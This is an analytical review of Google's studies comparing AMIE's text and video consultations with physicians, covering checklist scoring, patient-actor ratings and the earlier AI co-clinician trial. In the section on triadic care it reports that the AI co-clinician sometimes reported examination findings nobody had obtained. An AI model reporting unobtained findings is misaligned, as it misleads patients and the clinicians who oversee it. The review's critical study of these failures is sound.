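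The gastritis checklist suggests how a system that can't see might earn points for perception. One item is seeing where Maria Lopez points. By text, AMIE could ask her to put a finger on the sore spot and describe where it is. Another item is checking whether she looks tired or pale, and AMIE could ask whether she feels tired or whether anyone has told her she looks pale. An evaluator who gave half credit for each of the four perception items would give a perception score of 50%.

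One actor recalled in an interview that the text version prompted them to make a movement and then describe what happened. Another thought AMIE was more likely than the doctors to attempt an examination, whether by video or by text. The general measure gives credit for asking for a movement and confirming the finding in words, both of which can be done in a typed conversation.

So a clinician can score fairly well here by asking, without seeing anything. That's reasonable for some examinations. If a patient presses on her own belly, she has to say whether it hurts in any case, and a typed answer is nearly as good as a spoken one. The pronator drift test is different because someone else has to watch the patient's arms. A typed report of that test is nearly useless, but the clinician could earn the same credit for requesting the test.

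The doctors may have noticed a good deal but requested few checks and rarely mentioned what they saw, whereas AMIE (Text) requested many checks and saw none of them. Both approaches can produce similar totals, so similar totals don't show that the doctors saw little more than a system with no camera. Scoring each item twice, once for the request and once for whether the finding was right, would distinguish the two.

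The 33-point gap between the two versions of AMIE is better evidence that seeing and hearing the patient helped, since both versions tend to ask. The gap may still be somewhat too large, because evaluators could tell when a consultation had taken place by text, and some may have withheld perception points for that reason alone.

### What typing cost the doctors

The main study had no group of doctors working by text, but the pilot did. Its 20 patients each consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text, by voice alone and by video, for a total of 120 consultations. Each patient saw three different doctors, so none of the doctors already knew the case. An auto-rater scored all the consultations on the 20-point checklists.

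| | Text | Voice only | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 55.6% (48.5–62.5%) | 66.7% (60.5–73.0%) | 68.9% (58.2–79.0%) |
| AMIE | 72.4% (67.1–77.1%) | 73.7% (66.7–79.7%) | 79.7% (74.0–85.2%) |

The doctors gained 11 percentage points from adding voice to text chat and only 2 more from adding video. AMIE gained 1 point from voice and 6 more from video. As a result, AMIE led the doctors by 17 points in text, 7 in voice and 11 in video.

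The doctors improved most in history-taking, from 57.5% by text to 77.5% by voice, almost matching AMIE's 78.3%. With the gastritis weights, history-taking accounts for more than half of their gain from speaking. The most likely reason is that typing is slow. One actor said text consultations took 15 to 20 minutes and video calls 5 to 10, and another complained of frustrating waits between human doctors' messages. Doctors who have to type every question will probably ask fewer, whereas AMIE can write a paragraph in seconds.

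This supports Nagda and colleagues' suspicion that the earlier text-chat studies made doctors look worse than they are. If the pilot is representative, AMIE's lead over doctors shrinks by more than a third when both use video instead of text.

Typing seems to have handicapped the doctors much less in diagnosis. Their reasoning score was 75% by text, 80% by voice and 76% by video, which is no clear change with 20 cases. That fits the first large text study, in which AMIE diagnosed patients about as accurately from the doctors' typed conversations as from its own. Typing may have made the doctors less thorough while still letting them gather the facts that decided the diagnosis. If so, the earlier results on history-taking should be discounted more than those on diagnosis.

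The pilot is weak evidence for any exact figure. The interval for the doctors on video is 21 points wide, and their intervals for text and voice overlap slightly. Their history score also fell from 77.5% by voice to 72.5% by video. There's no obvious reason video would make them worse at asking questions, so that 5-point drop may well be chance. The doctors were also still getting used to the software. The auto-rater worked from transcripts, so its scores couldn't reflect a reassuring tone of voice, and they may have been higher for spoken conversations just because people say more than they type.

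### Why sight barely changed the diagnosis

One reason is that AMIE (Text) left little room for improvement. It ranked the right condition first in 90 of 100 cases and among its top three in 97. Nagda and colleagues suggest that performance on these simulated cases is approaching its ceiling. A study of this size also can't reliably detect a benefit of two or three percentage points, so video may have helped a little.

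The cases could also be solved in words. Nagda and colleagues write that they didn't design the scenarios to make a text consultation impossible. In Maria Lopez's case, a typed question about medicines is enough to find out that she takes ibuprofen, and her grimace and her hand on her stomach only confirm what she would say anyway.

The actors had also studied their symptoms in advance. A real patient might know half of what is in Maria's script and struggle to type it, so the study probably understates how much information a text chat loses.

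Nagda and colleagues also cite older research on how often a patient's history is enough for a diagnosis. In the best-known study, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (1975), Hampton, Harrison and colleagues followed 80 new patients at a British hospital's outpatient clinic. The physician wrote down a diagnosis after reading the family doctor's letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. At each stage the physician could name up to three conditions and divide ten points of confidence among them, with "don't know" as another option. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the final diagnosis.

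The physicians had the right diagnosis after reading the letter and taking the history in 66 of the 80 patients (82.5%). The examination helped with the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests helped in another seven. Later studies mostly found similar results. In *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (2003), Benseñor gives the figure as 76% in Peterson and colleagues' 1992 study of US outpatients and 56% in a 1979 study of 630 patients. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, found that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients.

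These figures help to explain AMIE's results, but they support text chat less strongly than they seem to, because the physicians in Hampton and colleagues' study took the history face to face. They could see whether a patient was breathless, limping or jaundiced, and anything they noticed while talking counted as part of the history. They also started with a letter from a doctor who, in many cases, had already examined the patient. The diagnosis in the letter matched the final one in 37 of the 80 cases.

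Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, because a physical measurement had already settled the diagnosis. If those patients were counted as diagnosed by examination, the share diagnosed from their history would fall from 82.5% to 55%.

Still, the study gives good reason to expect little from video, because much of what an in-person examination adds is unavailable by video as well as by text. Six patients' diagnoses changed after the examination, and in each case either the original or the revised diagnosis was a problem with the heart or circulation. Two patients had heart murmurs, and another had a narrowed heart valve that the physician had mistaken for heart failure from high blood pressure. Finding such problems usually requires a stethoscope, a blood pressure cuff or touch, which a doctor can't use on a video call.

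An examination can also be useful without changing the leading diagnosis. In Hampton and colleagues' study of 80 patients, it changed the physicians' confidence in their diagnosis for 25, usually upwards. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* found that examinations did little to produce the correct hypothesis but did more to rule out alternatives. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure that benefit. A doctor who suspects a pulled muscle and then watches the patient move the shoulder freely has the same diagnosis but better grounds for not ordering a scan.

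How much an examination matters also depends on how ill the patients are. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their results to emergencies, where physical signs may be decisive. In *Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients*, about one hospital patient in four had a physical finding that substantially affected their care, and some of those findings led to urgent surgery. The August study included no inpatients.

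### Telephone against video

Research comparing doctors' phone and video calls with patients might show what video adds. Nagda and colleagues cite two reviews with differing findings.

*Comparison of Telephone and Video Telehealth Consultations* (Byambasuren, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 randomized trials with 1,719 participants and found no notable difference in how well patients did by telephone or by video. None of the trials was about making a diagnosis or starting a new treatment, and none took place in primary care. Most concerned follow-up, monitoring or rehabilitation after hospital care, and three were about giving up smoking, which a nurse can encourage with little need to see the patient. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence on whether AMIE needs a camera to diagnose a new patient.

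The other review, *Videoconference compared to telephone in healthcare delivery* (2018), found greater diagnostic accuracy and fewer medication errors with video. The benefits for clinicians were clearest in stroke care. But the review included only eight studies, and a later trial casts doubt on the medication-error result. In *Telemedicine vs Telephone Consultations and Medication Prescribing Errors Among Referring Physicians* (2024), emergency doctors treating critically ill children consulted a specialist by video or by phone. Errors affected 12.5% of the children in the video group and 12.6% in the phone group. An earlier study, *Telemedicine consultations and medication errors in rural emergency departments* (Dharmar, Kuppermann and Romano, 2013), had linked video to fewer errors, but it used past cases in which the method hadn't been assigned at random.

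A much larger comparison, in primary care, has a similar weakness. Beirão, Pinto and colleagues (2026) analyzed 184,308 consultations on a private Portuguese platform in *Comparing the quality of video and phone consultations in primary care telemedicine*. Within a week, 10.8% of video consultations led to another appointment request, compared with 16.7% of phone consultations. But patients chose the method themselves, and those who phoned were much older (median age 48, against 31) and may have been sicker. Beirão and colleagues adjusted for age but had no data on how ill patients were, and they warn against taking the result as proof that video is better.

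The broadest review, *Telephone versus video consultations* (Caffery, Catapan and colleagues, 2025), covered 79 articles. Video was more effective in 40 and the telephone in 3, while 28 found them equivalent. Video appeared to do better when the clinician needed visual information, when the patient had trouble communicating verbally, or when the outcome depended on keeping the patient engaged. If so, an average over many kinds of patient will hide most of the benefit.

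All of this research compares voice alone with voice and video, whereas AMIE (Text) had neither. Only the pilot separates the effects of voice and video for AMIE. In the pilot, AMIE scored 42.5% for perception and examination by text, 52.1% by voice and 70.4% by video, so hearing the patient may account for some of the improvement that the main study attributes to video.

### When words aren't enough

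Nagda and colleagues argue that a clinician can often make up for a missed visual sign by asking another question. On this view, video matters most when questions don't help, as when a patient names one medicine while holding up another.

Suppose Maria Lopez had confused her tablets and said she was taking acetaminophen for her knee when the bottle in her hand was labeled ibuprofen. By text, AMIE could ask about her medicines three times and get the same mistaken answer. It might still suggest gastritis from the pattern of pain, but it wouldn't tell her to stop the ibuprofen that was causing it. On a video call, AMIE could read the label if the camera was sharp enough.

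Text also fails when the patient doesn't know there is anything to report. Someone with jaundice may not have noticed that the whites of their eyes have turned yellow. A man who describes his chest pain as mild may be sweating heavily. A good questioner might uncover some of these signs, but only by thinking to ask about them, and the camera would help most when nothing in the conversation had suggested them.

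A third group of patients can't describe their symptoms well. A patient whose speech has become slurred, or who is confused after a stroke, may type little that makes sense, or nothing, but their voice and face could reveal the emergency within seconds.

A better test of video would use pairs of patients who give identical answers but differ in one visible sign that changes the diagnosis. For example, two patients might both report a sore calf, but only one has a visibly swollen leg. A system given only their answers would have to guess which patient had which diagnosis, so any advantage from video would show up in top-1 accuracy. Nagda and colleagues included a few deliberately difficult examples in their automated tests and suggest adding more in which the patient's words contradict what the camera shows. A study with actors might need make-up or props to produce the signs.

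For video to help, AMIE would also have to detect the sign. Seeing the eye movements of patients with sudden dizziness ought to change the diagnosis, because few of them could describe those movements in a chat. But AMIE (Video) scored only 3% on the clips of nystagmus, so for now a camera would probably help it little with these patients.

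## How the patient actors judged AMIE and the physicians

After each consultation, the patient actor answered 26 questions about the clinician and three about the means of communication. On average, the actors rated AMIE (Video) higher than the physicians on 19 of the 26 questions, lower on five and the same on two. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and both favored AMIE. The actors gave AMIE 91% and the physicians 81% for assessing their condition, and 88% and 79% for explaining it.

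| What the actors rated | AMIE (Video) | Physicians | AMIE (Text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the condition | 91% | 81% | 89% |
| Explaining the condition | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| Listening | 87% | 87% | 83% |
| Putting the patient at ease | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Empathy | 76% | 69% | 70% |
| Building rapport | 81% | 82% | 66% |
| Building a partnership | 66% | 74% | 55% |
| Interest in the patient as a person | 67% | 77% | 57% |
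| Confidence in the care | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| Happy to see this clinician again | 91% | 81% | 74% |

The first five rows come from five-grade scales and the rest from yes-or-no questions.

AMIE's two significant leads only just reach significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.045 each. Fifteen actors gave all the ratings, so an actor who particularly liked AMIE's explanations could have favored it in six or seven scenarios. The statistical tests don't account for this, and if they did, either p-value might rise above 0.05.

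The physicians' largest leads were in showing interest in the patient as a person (10 percentage points) and building a partnership (8 points). AMIE had leads just as large in whether the actors would happily see the clinician again and in their confidence in the care. None of the four differences was significant, and the physicians' lead in partnership and AMIE's lead in confidence deserve equal weight. A study would need roughly 500 consultations on each side to have a good chance of detecting an 8-point gap, if the consultations are treated as independent.

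### Two accounts of rapport

Nagda and colleagues write in their abstract that physicians "were preferred for rapport and partnership building", but they mention only in the results that the difference wasn't significant. On Google's blog, Palepu and Schaekermann write that the actors rated AMIE (Video) favorably on "empathy, rapport, and confidence in care" compared with both the physicians and AMIE (Text).

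The patient actors' ratings don't show that either AMIE or the doctors were better at rapport. A reader would conclude from the abstract alone that the doctors were better, and from the blog alone that AMIE was. The doctors scored 82% and AMIE 81%, a difference of about one consultation in 100. AMIE (Video) averaged higher in the blog's other five comparisons, but none of the six differences is significant.

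### Taking part in a conversation and watching it

The clinical evaluators saw much larger differences than the actors did. They rated AMIE 14 percentage points higher than the doctors for active listening, whereas the actors rated the two equally. The evaluators also rated AMIE higher for fostering a relationship (80% to 69%), while the actors rated the doctors the same as AMIE or slightly higher on rapport, partnership and interest in the person. Both groups rated AMIE higher on empathy, the evaluators by 11 or 12 points, depending on the scale, and the actors by 7.

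This kind of disagreement is common with human doctors too. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) filmed real appointments at English general practices and had patients rate the doctor immediately afterwards. Four physicians who taught communication skills then scored 56 of the recordings. The patients' scores correlated only weakly with the physicians', at 0.29. Patients nearly always liked the consultations that the physicians rated highly. But among the 19 consultations that the physicians rated lowest, eight patients gave the doctor at least 75 out of 100.

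Burt and colleagues offer two reasons. Trained raters judge whether a doctor follows good practice, while patients report how the conversation affected them. Patients may also hold back criticism of a doctor they depend on. The second reason hardly applies to actors, who don't depend on these doctors, but the first could well apply. For example, a doctor who digresses about his own health problems may lose marks for technique but still leave the patient feeling that he took an interest.

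Random disagreements between actors and evaluators about single consultations should mostly cancel out over 100 of them, so any real difference between the two groups' averages must have a systematic cause. But Nagda and colleagues didn't test whether the difference they found was larger than chance would produce.

Onlookers may give language models particular credit for how they express sympathy. In one experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 247 people read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, each with one reply from ChatGPT and one from a trained crisis-line volunteer. The readers rated ChatGPT's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' 3.47. ChatGPT's lead was less than half as large among readers who knew which reply was which. In another experiment,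 readers rated ChatGPT's replies higher for showing understanding, which included restating what the person had said and asking for more detail. An evaluator with a transcript can easily spot these techniques. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for the person who receives the sympathy.

However, people sometimes rate AI replies higher even when they are the ones receiving them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) cites an experiment in which people described their own troubles and rated AI replies above human ones. The paper's own studies let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in various situations and chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the replies as more empathetic when they chose the AI.

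The actors in the August study would have been happy to see AMIE again after 91% of consultations and the doctors after 81%. But they rated each clinician separately and never had to pick one, so these figures don't show how many would choose AMIE if a doctor were available.

These experiments also used written replies, which have no spoken pauses. On a call, AMIE's pauses can make a caring sentence feel less caring. The evaluators heard the same pauses, but someone watching a recording knows that the call will continue, which the person on the call can't be sure of while waiting.

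### Speaking and typing

The actors preferred AMIE's video calls to its text chats. Video scored 88% for ease and convenience, compared with 71% for text. For feeling that the clinician fully understood their concerns, the actors gave video 90% and text 81%, and for communicating their health concerns effectively, they gave video 89% and text 79%. All three differences were highly significant. The doctors' video calls scored between 88% and 90% on the same questions, so the actors seem to have liked video about equally with AMIE and with the doctors.

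Nagda and colleagues write that the actors' ratings of AMIE's own behavior didn't differ significantly between video and text, but their results table shows two exceptions. The actors felt more at ease with AMIE (Video) than with the text version (84% vs. 76%, p = 0.0007) and were more often happy to see it again (91% vs. 74%, p = 0.038). In the body of the paper, Nagda and colleagues cite the second p-value as an example of a difference that wasn't significant.

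AMIE (Video) also scored higher than AMIE (Text) on all 24 other questions about the clinician. These questions overlap considerably, so the results aren't independent, but some of the gaps were large. Rapport, for example, was 81% by video and 66% by text. The two versions were almost equally good at diagnosis, so it's unlikely that the actors were simply rewarding better medical care.

AMIE's voice may explain more of this than the camera does, since AMIE has no face for the actor to see. One actor said in an interview that they really liked hearing a tone of voice, and another found audio better than text because it felt more like a real interaction. The pilot included voice-only consultations, but Nagda and colleagues report no actor ratings from it that could separate the effect of the voice from that of the camera.

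### Seven interviews

The manager of the OSCE laboratory interviewed seven of the 15 actors for about 25 minutes each. They may have been more polite about the project to the manager than they would have been to a stranger.

The actors described AMIE as thorough and unhurried. One said that it always asked whether there was anything to add before it finished, although its sessions were shorter. Another praised how it explained medical jargon. They also found its empathy consistent, whereas doctors could be warm in one conversation and cold in the next.

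The evaluators' scores offer some support for this. Both sides had the same number of consultations, so a wider confidence interval means that individual scores varied more. On the main empathy scale, the interval was 10 points wide for the doctors (66–76%) and 6 for AMIE (79–85%), so the doctors' scores varied roughly one and a half times as much. Some of that difference is unavoidable when comparing ten people with one system.

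The actors' complaints were about conversation. AMIE left awkward silences and offered little of the small talk that came naturally with the doctors, and the exchange could feel stiff. Two actors called the human doctor the "gold standard". One of them mentioned jokes and a doctor's memory of earlier conversations. The study had no return visits, so this actor was probably thinking of doctors in real life. Remarks about feeling rushed because another patient was in the waiting room may also have been about real life.

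Some actors preferred to type about private subjects. One would use text to ask about reproductive symptoms so that nobody nearby could hear, and another found the psychiatric scenarios easier with the anonymity of text. Text would also be useful on a crowded train. A service that offered only video might therefore lose some of the patients who most need to speak freely, even though the actors preferred video by a wide margin on average.

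Nagda and colleagues also conclude that patients want a human when an illness is serious. They report that actors were content to have AI deal with something like a sinus infection but wanted human contact for a life-threatening problem. The published quotations support only the narrower point that text felt inadequate for serious problems. One actor wanted "to hear a voice" in a case of stroke, and another preferred video during a blood pressure scare because typing was slow and stressful. AMIE (Video) has a voice and needs no typing. The actor who talked about stroke also said they would readily use AI in the middle of the night to decide whether to go to an emergency department, especially for something serious.

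Nagda and colleagues could check this using their existing ratings, by comparing the actors' confidence in AMIE and in the doctors separately for mild and dangerous conditions. They report only averages across all the scenarios.

### The doctors' hidden faces

The doctors kept their cameras off to match AMIE, and this probably hurt their ratings. One actor said that not seeing the provider's face made it hard to build a connection. In an online experiment, *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, participants rated physicians who showed empathy through behavior such as eye contact as warmer, more empathic and more competent than physicians who didn't. Hiding their faces may therefore have lowered the doctors' scores for assessing and explaining the condition as well as for rapport, and those are the two questions on which AMIE's lead was significant.

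Trials of face masks give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In *Effect of facemasks on empathy and relational continuity* (Wong, Yip and colleagues, 2013), nine Hong Kong doctors wore masks in randomly chosen clinic sessions. The 1,030 patients rated the doctors' empathy from 10 to 50, giving an average of 33.9 with a mask and 34.9 without. Masks had no significant effect on satisfaction. The one-point difference in empathy corresponds to 2.5 percentage points, about a third of AMIE's lead over the doctors in the actors' empathy ratings. A switched-off camera could lower ratings more, because a mask leaves the eyes visible.

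It is unclear whether masks do more damage between strangers, as most of the actors and doctors presumably were. Wong and colleagues found a loss of less than one point among patients who didn't know their doctor well and almost six points among those who did, but the second group had only 44 patients. By contrast, *Effects of face coverings on people and interactions in mental health settings*, a research review, cites two studies in which masks were more of a barrier between people who didn't know each other. *Impact of face masks on empathy and communication*, a study of patients with head and neck cancer, found no significant effect of masks on perceived empathy.

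Having the camera off may also have made some of the ten doctors seem more attentive. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients reacted badly to clinicians who looked away or didn't smile, and a doctor typing notes on an ordinary video call does both. On balance, though, the actors probably missed seeing the doctors' faces.

### Trust with nothing at stake

Actors are well placed to compare AMIE with doctors, because an actor who has presented the same complaint to both can tell if one explained the diagnosis more clearly.

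The actors may also have seen the correct diagnosis in their scenario packs, which a real patient wouldn't know. If so, they could have marked a clinician down for getting it wrong, and AMIE's higher score for assessing the condition would partly count its higher diagnostic accuracy a second time. Real patients usually have to judge by the clinician's manner. The systematic review *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* describes an experiment in which 80 lay people watched videos of a doctor and were less satisfied when the doctor expressed more uncertainty. Patients might also rate a confident AI more highly, even when its confidence isn't justified.

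The actors' answers to the questions closest to trust showed no clear difference between AMIE and the doctors. They rated the doctors 88% and AMIE 87% for being honest and trustworthy, and AMIE's 8-point lead in confidence in the care could be chance. But an actor takes no risk by trusting either. The actor playing Maria Lopez readily mentions the daily ibuprofen when asked, whereas a real patient may be too embarrassed to admit how much she drinks. A real patient in Maria's position would also have to decide whether to follow a synthetic voice's advice to stop the tablets that ease her knee.

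The actors also had far more practice with AMIE than a new patient would. Two-thirds of the 300 consultations were with one of AMIE's two versions, so each actor consulted it about 13 times on average, on top of the pilot. One actor felt the AI's voice improved over the sessions. Nagda and colleagues don't mention any change to the voice, so the actor may have got used to it.

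## Google's earlier video study, in which physicians did better

In May 2026, three months before the August study, Google published a similar comparison in which physicians clearly did better. Shah and colleagues tested the AI co-clinician, an earlier audio-visual system from an overlapping team, against three physicians and two other AI systems. The physicians earned 85% of the points on the case checklists, and the AI co-clinician earned 69%. The August study used a new system and a new test, and physicians earned 68% while AMIE (Video) earned 83%.

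The May study had 20 scenarios. Ten internal medicine residents played the patients. Each scenario ran four times in random order, once with a physician and once with each AI system. A second resident repeated ten of the scenarios, which brought the total to 120 consultations. As in August, the patients could hear the doctors but not see them.

### Two agents and a patient with double vision

The AI co-clinician has two agents, a Talker and a Planner, with much the same jobs as their counterparts in AMIE (Video). It has no Perception agent, so the Talker interprets the video and sound by itself.

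Shah and colleagues illustrate the Planner's work with a patient who has myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire abnormally fast. When the patient reports seeing double, the Planner adds a goal to inspect the eyes, and the Talker stops asking questions and starts the inspection. Over the next few turns, it has the patient look in one direction at a time, and the double vision gets worse. Later the patient holds out both arms, but too briefly to show much about whether the muscles tire, so the Planner keeps the goal open. The Talker then asks the patient to hold them out for 30 seconds, and the arms drift.

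The system also told a patient with this disease to "follow my finger", although it has no finger. It apparently repeated this standard clinic instruction without adapting it to a video call.

### A builder who says his back hurts

In the example scenario that Shah and colleagues publish, a 32-year-old construction worker complains of upper back pain that began two weeks ago after he lifted heavy plywood. The pain is dull and worse at night, and neither rest nor ibuprofen has helped.

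The patient has actually torn his supraspinatus, a rotator cuff muscle in the shoulder that helps lift the arm, but he won't admit that lifting the arm hurts unless the doctor presses him on it. The key examination is the "empty can" test, in which the patient holds the arm out as if pouring from a can and tries to raise it against resistance. In a clinic, the doctor pushes down on the arm. In the sample script for video, the patient instead holds something light, such as a water bottle, then struggles and grimaces.

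The checklist has 14 items worth two points each. Five are examination tasks, including the empty can test and having the patient press on both the back and the shoulder. The doctor should also recognise the tear, avoid unnecessary scans, recommend physical therapy and treatment at home, and rule out a heart attack or a tear in the aorta.

The AI co-clinician handled this case well. It looked beyond back pain, and the empty can test it guided revealed the pain and weakness. But the patient was unusually helpful, because the resident playing him knew what the test was meant to detect. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that residents probably followed instructions very precisely. A real builder might hold his arm at the wrong angle and say it hurts everywhere.

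Besides the checklist for each case, the residents used TelePACES, an adaptation of the PACES exam for video consultations. It has 16 general questions, such as how thoroughly the doctor asked about past illnesses and how empathic the doctor was, each with five grades. For the differential diagnosis, the lowest grade means a poor list that omits the correct condition, and the highest means a sensible list that includes it.

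### The scores

The checklists cover seven areas.

| Area | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime | AI co-clinician without Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 92% | 92% | 55% | 57% |
| History | 93% | 80% | 48% | 37% |
| Reasoning | 90% | 75% | 38% | 27% |
| Communication | 92% | 75% | 35% | 32% |
| Treatment | 88% | 69% | 43% | 22% |
| Warning signs | 87% | 67% | 20% | 18% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 18% | 9% |
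| Total | 85% | 69% | 35% | 25% |

The AI co-clinician matched the physicians only on triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. Its largest deficit was in physical examination, but even without that area, the physicians would lead by about 90% to 76% if the other six counted equally.

Shah and colleagues call the AI co-clinician "statistically non-inferior" to the physicians in communication, despite a gap of 17 percentage points. They don't specify a non-inferiority margin, so the phrase seems to mean only that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

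According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, the AI matched or beat physicians in 68 of 140 areas, which are seven checklist areas counted separately for each of 20 scenarios. Those 68 include 49 ties and only 19 areas in which the AI scored higher, while physicians scored higher in the other 72. Ties are more likely when an area has only one item worth up to two points, as four of the seven do in the shoulder case.

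On TelePACES, the AI co-clinician scored fairly close to the physicians in differential diagnosis (73% versus 84%) and management (82% versus 90%). The gap was by far the widest in asking about past illnesses, where the AI scored 39% and the physicians scored 93%.

The general questions didn't capture some serious failures. In a case of depression, the AI co-clinician didn't properly ask about self-harm. In a case of pancreatitis, the patient pointed to the navel, but the system took this to mean the upper belly. It then inferred rebound tenderness, which is pain when someone presses on the belly and suddenly lets go, without asking enough to establish it. Shah and colleagues conclude that general ratings designed for medical students may not expose an AI system's dangerous errors. A student who forgets to ask about self-harm will often seem unsure in other ways, but the AI co-clinician remained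 articulate and professional even when it left out important questions.

### How far GPT-Realtime trailed

GPT-Realtime, OpenAI's voice model, got about half the AI co-clinician's overall score and scored lower in all seven areas. In the 140 comparisons by scenario and area, it did better in 8, worse in 100 and the same in 32. On TelePACES, the AI co-clinician scored significantly higher on everything except empathy.

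The Decoder took the study as evidence that ChatGPT's voice mode isn't ready for serious tasks, let alone medical consultations. A score of 20% for checking warning signs supports the medical part. But the comparison is weak evidence of whether Google or OpenAI has the better voice model. Without its Planner, Google's system scored 25%, ten points below GPT-Realtime, and nobody tested GPT-Realtime with a planning agent. The AI co-clinician's lead is therefore mainly evidence that adding a planning agent helps.

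GPT-Realtime also couldn't take in continuous video, so the researchers let it request still images from the call, which they considered the best available approximation. They used a version from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT Realtime 2.

### What changed by August

Both the AI system and the test changed between the two studies.

| | May | August |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | AI co-clinician, with two agents running in sequence | AMIE (Video), with three agents running in parallel |
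| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Scenarios | 20, chosen because sights or sounds were critical | 100, not designed to defeat a text consultation |
| Patients | 10 residents | 15 professional actors |
| Physicians | 3 academic internists | 10 physicians, mostly in family medicine |
| Scorers | The residents who played the patients | 20 independent physicians |
| Basis for scoring | The consultation | The consultation and a written questionnaire |

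The papers appeared three months apart, but the consultations in the May paper took place between October 2025 and February 2026, so the developers probably had more than three months to improve the system.

The published evidence suggests that the new design accounts for some of the improvement. In simulations of the 20 May scenarios, Nagda and colleagues found that AMIE (Video) substantially outperformed the AI co-clinician's design even after they moved that design to Gemini 3 Flash, so the newer Flash model can't explain the whole improvement. However, AMIE's Perception agent runs on the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the team had refined AMIE's instructions using these same scenarios. They don't report testing the old design on its original model, so it is unclear how much the model upgrade alone contributed.

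AMIE (Text) outscored the doctors on the checklists (75% to 68%) without video or spoken conversation, so the Perception agent and the faster replies probably don't explain why AMIE outperformed them in August.

Better history-taking is a more likely reason. Clearer instructions can fix omissions like the AI co-clinician's failure to ask about past illnesses, and Nagda and colleagues made complete history-taking a focus of development. In August, the evaluators scored AMIE higher than the doctors on history. These scores are consistent with this explanation, but no published experiment isolates the effect of better history-taking.

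There is even less evidence about the effect of the changes in the test, because no group of patients or physicians saw both systems. Some features of the May study may have favored the doctors. The three internists worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Stanford, where other physicians had written the scenarios and the residents were training. The residents didn't know which AI system they were speaking to, but they knew when they had a physician, and some may have been scoring a senior colleague. They gave the physicians 93% for empathy and the AI co-clinician 73%. The professional actors in the August study, who had less reason to defer to the doctors, gave their physicians 69% and AMIE 76%, a difference that wasn't significant.

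The choice of scenarios may have mattered too. In the May study, the diagnosis often depended on a visible sign, which may have prompted the physicians to look for one. They earned 73% of the points for physical examination with their faces hidden, so hiding the doctor's face doesn't prevent a good examination by video. The August physicians saw a broader mix of cases and earned only 47% for perception and examination.

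When the August evaluators scored AMIE's diagnosis and treatment plan, they also had the report it wrote after the call. The May residents scored the consultation itself as soon as it ended.

### Why the scores can't be subtracted

The rise in the Google AI's score from 69% to 83% doesn't reliably measure how much the AI improved, because physicians' scores fell by 17 percentage points between the same two studies. Doctors in general did not become that much worse, so either the August physicians were weaker, the August test was harder, or both.

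It isn't possible to tell from the published scores how much the AI improved, because the two tests may have differed in difficulty and the two groups of physicians in skill. If the tests were equally hard and the August physicians were weaker, the AI improved by about 14 points. If the physicians were equally good and the August test lowered everyone's score by 17 points, AMIE (Video) is about 31 points better than the AI co-clinician. The improvement could also be smaller than 14 points, if the August test was easier and its physicians were much weaker.

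A percentage point also means something different in each study. Physical examination accounts for 10 of the 28 points in the shoulder case from May, while perception and examination together account for 4 of 20 in the gastritis case from August.

Three physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and Shah and colleagues describe theirs as a narrow sample. Neither the May result, in which doctors outperformed the AI co-clinician, nor the August result, in which they fell short of AMIE, generalizes to doctors as a whole. Including the AI co-clinician in the August study would have been a useful check, because both systems would have seen the same patients. Having the three May internists see some of those patients too would have shown how much the choice of doctors mattered.

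### A doctor, a patient and an AI

Google DeepMind's *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (2026) proposes "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients under the authority of their physician. The name "co-clinician" reflects this intended role. One reason the announcement gives is a global shortage of health workers, which the World Health Organization forecasts will exceed 10 million by 2030. An AI that took histories and guided simple examinations could let each doctor care for more patients while keeping control of decisions.

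Shah and colleagues' main argument for keeping a doctor involved is safety. The AI co-clinician's weaknesses were in warning signs and physical examination, where a mistake can be dangerous, and it sometimes reported findings nobody had obtained. They add that good treatment depends on things a constructed case can't fully capture, such as a patient's values and what the local health system can provide. Keeping a doctor involved would also meet the legal requirement for professional approval that Stutz and Harris describe.

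AMIE (Video)'s August scores weaken the argument that an AI needs supervision because it performs worse than a doctor. They don't affect the legal argument for supervision. AMIE also still missed visible signs and sometimes gave no advice about warning signs.

Shah and colleagues also see benefits that a doctor alone might not provide. An AI could perform an examination the same way each time, summarise the visit, and call in the doctor when its uncertainty or the risk was high. It could also remember every earlier conversation. They cite research linking continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) with lower mortality, and note that this continuity has been declining in England. An AI's memory might help, but it isn't clear that memory explains the lower mortality. Patients may also be more willing to tell a familiar doctor about an embarrassing symptom, or to follow that doctor's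 advice.

Google has some evidence that the system could be useful to doctors as well as patients. In a separate written test with 98 primary care questions, Google DeepMind found a critical error in only one of the AI co-clinician's answers. The Decoder reports that physicians preferred its answers to those of GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, with 5 neutral ratings. That comparison, which The Decoder used for its headline, involved no video or patients.

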